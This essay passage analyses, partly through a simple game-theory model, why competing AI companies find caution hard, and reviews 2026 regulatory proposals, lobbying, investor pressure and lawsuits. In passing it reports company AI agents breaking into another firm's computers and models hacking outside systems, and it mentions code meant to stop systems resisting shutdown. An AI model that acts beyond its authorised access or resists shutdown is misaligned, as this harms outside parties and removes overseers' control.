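The companies' strongest reply to their critics is that a company that holds back alone falls behind and changes little, because people can get much the same product from a competitor. If OpenAI had given GPT-4o's users a year's notice instead of two weeks, for example, its rivals would not have had to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". OpenAI has called for shared rules because of the same worry.

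### A game with two companies

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each can be cautious or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Whatever B does, A gets one point more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

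If a government takes 2 points from any company that races, a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, and two racers get nothing. Whatever the other company does, caution now earns one point more than racing, so both companies are cautious and neither is penalized. Any penalty above 1 point would be enough if racers were certain to be penalized. If they might escape, a penalty of 2 works only when the chance of being penalized is more than one half.

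The game is a weaker defense of the companies than it seems. Caution lowers A's payoff by exactly one point, so if A valued the public's independence at more than one point, it would be cautious even while B raced. Competition means a company has to give something up to act on a concern, and a company that refuses presumably cares less about the concern than about what it would lose.

A company has a better excuse if its caution would achieve nothing. If B would sign up every customer A turned away, people would end up just as dependent, and A would have given up a point and gained only a clear conscience. But Altman rejected this excuse at Dreamforce, at least on safety.

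### What the game leaves out

Real companies make this choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B both start out cautious, but each will race forever once the other has raced. A company that races first gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always p, the expected loss is p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p), which at least equals the one-point gain when p is at least one half. Caution can then last without government intervention, provided each company can see what the other is doing.

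Evaluators inside the companies make it easier to see which ones are racing. Recursive self-improvement makes lasting caution less likely, because a company that expects one big lead to decide the contest has no later rounds to worry about.

Amodei also thinks responsible practices attract recruits and customers. If that benefit were worth more than one point, it would make caution the better choice in the game, just as the penalty does. Amodei admits to "a real tension" in this strategy, because it works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

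The table leaves out the public, which matters for dependence because two companies could agree to make it hard for customers to leave, and both could profit. OpenAI argued in its post of 30 November that competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". A firm that can switch from ChatGPT to Claude is less dependent on OpenAI, even if it couldn't manage without AI. The rivalry that makes it harder for a company to be cautious therefore also protects customers, and an agreement to slow down would have to keep companies competing for them.

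### What the leaders have asked for in public

A company that wants to be cautious but fears being alone should welcome the penalty, because it raises both companies' payoffs from 2 to 3. But a company with no concern gains just as much, unless it expects to race alone and get 4, in which case it would prefer no rules. Asking for binding rules is therefore weak evidence of concern, while opposing them undermines the excuse that competition prevents caution.

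In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed within hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to admit evaluators too (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). OpenAI announced its evaluators two months later.

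Amodei also wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. This part of the companies' reply is sound, because competition law generally, and rightly, forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

Constantin reports that Altman took the request to the UN Security Council later that month, saying that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

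The companies got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead of a law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

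In the game, a moral obligation lowers a racer's score only through embarrassment. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, described it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

On 30 November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Such lawsuits also penalise racing, but only after someone has been hurt.

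*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics thought it too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts said it would still allow dangerous progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until federal safeguards exist.

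None of Amodei's five elements is about dependence. An earlier Anthropic proposal, from June, comes closer. It included capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Capital accounts could give people assets of their own to live on, which no employer or AI company could withdraw. Anthropic would do more for people who fear dependence if it pressed for these measures as hard as it presses for audits.

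### What Anthropic's draft bill would have done

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July.

Both bills require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risks. But Anthropic's draft set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

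Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. In the game, these rules lower the chance that a racer is penalized. If that chance falls below one half, a penalty of 2 no longer deters anyone.

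The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Hashim says it would have done this much like the FRONTIER Act, but would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Amodei's company had said that Congress shouldn't override state law without passing a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. The draft did have better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and AI that does AI research.

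Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that the text turned Anthropic's existing framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices. The text left out newer ideas, including Amodei's on pacing, because the company was still working out whether they could become law.

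On 7 December Amodei said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the people putting Anthropic's requests to Congress weren't acting on the concern its chief executive had expressed in public. That is bad for Anthropic because lawmakers work from drafts, and this one was already circulating while Amodei was calling for stronger rules. His November principles are much closer to what he had been saying in public, but they came after the backlash, so they don't show what Anthropic would have asked for without it.

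### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI's requests of government have also changed. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That May, Altman told a Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI. By June 2026 OpenAI had published a framework for federal rules that included a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates frontier models. An analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that the framework's obligations form a sequence, though they read like a list, and that the sequence has prerequisites OpenAI doesn't state.

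A company can reasonably change its mind after its agents break into another company's computers. Amodei has also changed his mind, and now says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but makes sense today.

OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta disclosed about $26 million. These sums are small for companies of this size and don't show what the lobbyists asked for.

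Election spending shows more clearly which AI policies donors favour. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a single national AI policy over separate state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

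Brockman gave his own money, so his donations aren't OpenAI's decisions. But in November 2026 he signed the company's call for shared limits on superintelligence. A single national rule could impose such limits better than fifty state laws could. If Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with little, however, companies would have less to fear from racing. Critics could fairly ask Brockman which national rule his donations are meant to bring about.

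The companies have also been able to support bills written by others, such as the FRONTIER Act. Senate negotiators drafted another that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. A company that says it can't hold back alone could say which version of such a bill it would accept, and with what penalty.

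### Pressure from investors

Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which describes the company to investors before it sells shares to the public, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. According to Basu, it also warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what shapes Anthropic's decisions.

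Anthropic's spending commitments are more informative. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) takes its figures from a securities filing of 2 November. Anthropic had committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it made an operating loss of $567 million.

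At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years to bring in that much revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did that quarter, the company would need about two. These are rough estimates, since the payments fall due over time and the company has other costs, but they show how much the plan relies on fast growth. The commitments would be very hard to meet if growth slowed, and having customers who can't easily leave would help the company meet them.

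Anthropic agreed to those commitments, so it can't blame its competitors for them. It might answer that a company without enough computing power would soon stop being a frontier lab. Even so, it delayed pretraining its next model four weeks after the filing, so pressure from investors evidently leaves some room for caution about safety.

Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thinks such decisions would be harder with public shareholders. But OpenAI was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives, who had no public shareholders to answer to, had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

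Concentrated investment adds to the pressure. A firm with 80% of its money in AI, as Iconiq reportedly has, would lose heavily from a long slowdown that a firm with 5% could easily absorb. But the concentrated investor would also lose more if an accident turned the public against AI. That gives it some reason to support caution about safety, but no comparable reason to worry about customers who can't leave.

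OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Their directors could therefore approve an export tool even if it reduced sales, although shareholders could still sell their shares or vote for other directors.

### Whether strict rules would entrench the largest companies

Altman aimed his August warning about AI in too few hands at people who want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a veiled reference to Amodei and his calls for regulation. Altman later backed Amodei's call to slow down. Axios noted in June that others have accused Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said at Dreamforce that AI needed no new laws, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating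 government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so it would lose sales if they slowed down.

The worry about dominance has a basis. If a law required tests costing $20 million a year, Anthropic could pay for them with less than three hours' revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up might have to spend everything it had. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

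Anthropic's leaked draft also doesn't fit the accusation well, because a company trying to shut out competitors with expensive audits would probably not have let auditors certify themselves. Mowshowitz's explanation, which Hashim quotes, is that Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worries about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

The conflict is greater over open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. These models reduce dependence on one company, but a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect ban them. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American companies to release more open-weight models. Anthropic declined to endorse such models in July and has never released one. OpenAI released two in 2025 but keeps its most powerful models closed.

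Legislators could protect against both dangers by restricting only the most capable models and allowing open weights below that level. They could also require every large supplier to offer portability. A frontier lab that supported such a rule would be hard to accuse of entrenching itself.

### What say the public has

Voters may get more influence over AI in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled as Republicans follow Trump's lead in dismissing calls for regulation. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, but the White House could still resist it.

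On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. Their suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

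If the suit succeeded, it would stop all five companies at once, so none of them would be holding back alone, though foreign companies could carry on. The suit also makes it riskier for executives to voice fears, since opponents can now quote them in court. That risk could make their future warnings more credible, but it could also lead them to keep quiet. Calvin thought Anthropic's October draft law would make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are now, so a law like it might have made such a suit harder to win.

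Companies can also consult the public, as Microsoft is doing on the code that would forbid its systems to resist shutdown. Microsoft remains free to ignore the responses, but it could give them more weight by publishing them and explaining which ones changed the code. It could also ask whether customers could manage after a shutdown.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could cover companies that an American law can't.

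International principles would ease the competitive pressure on companies only if governments enforced them. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in December, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. Waiting makes sense if Britain fears driving companies abroad, but companies make the same argument about acting before their rivals. Britain could pass a law that takes effect once enough other countries have passed similar ones. Each frontier lab could likewise bind itself to let customers leave easily as soon as two or three named rivals did the same.
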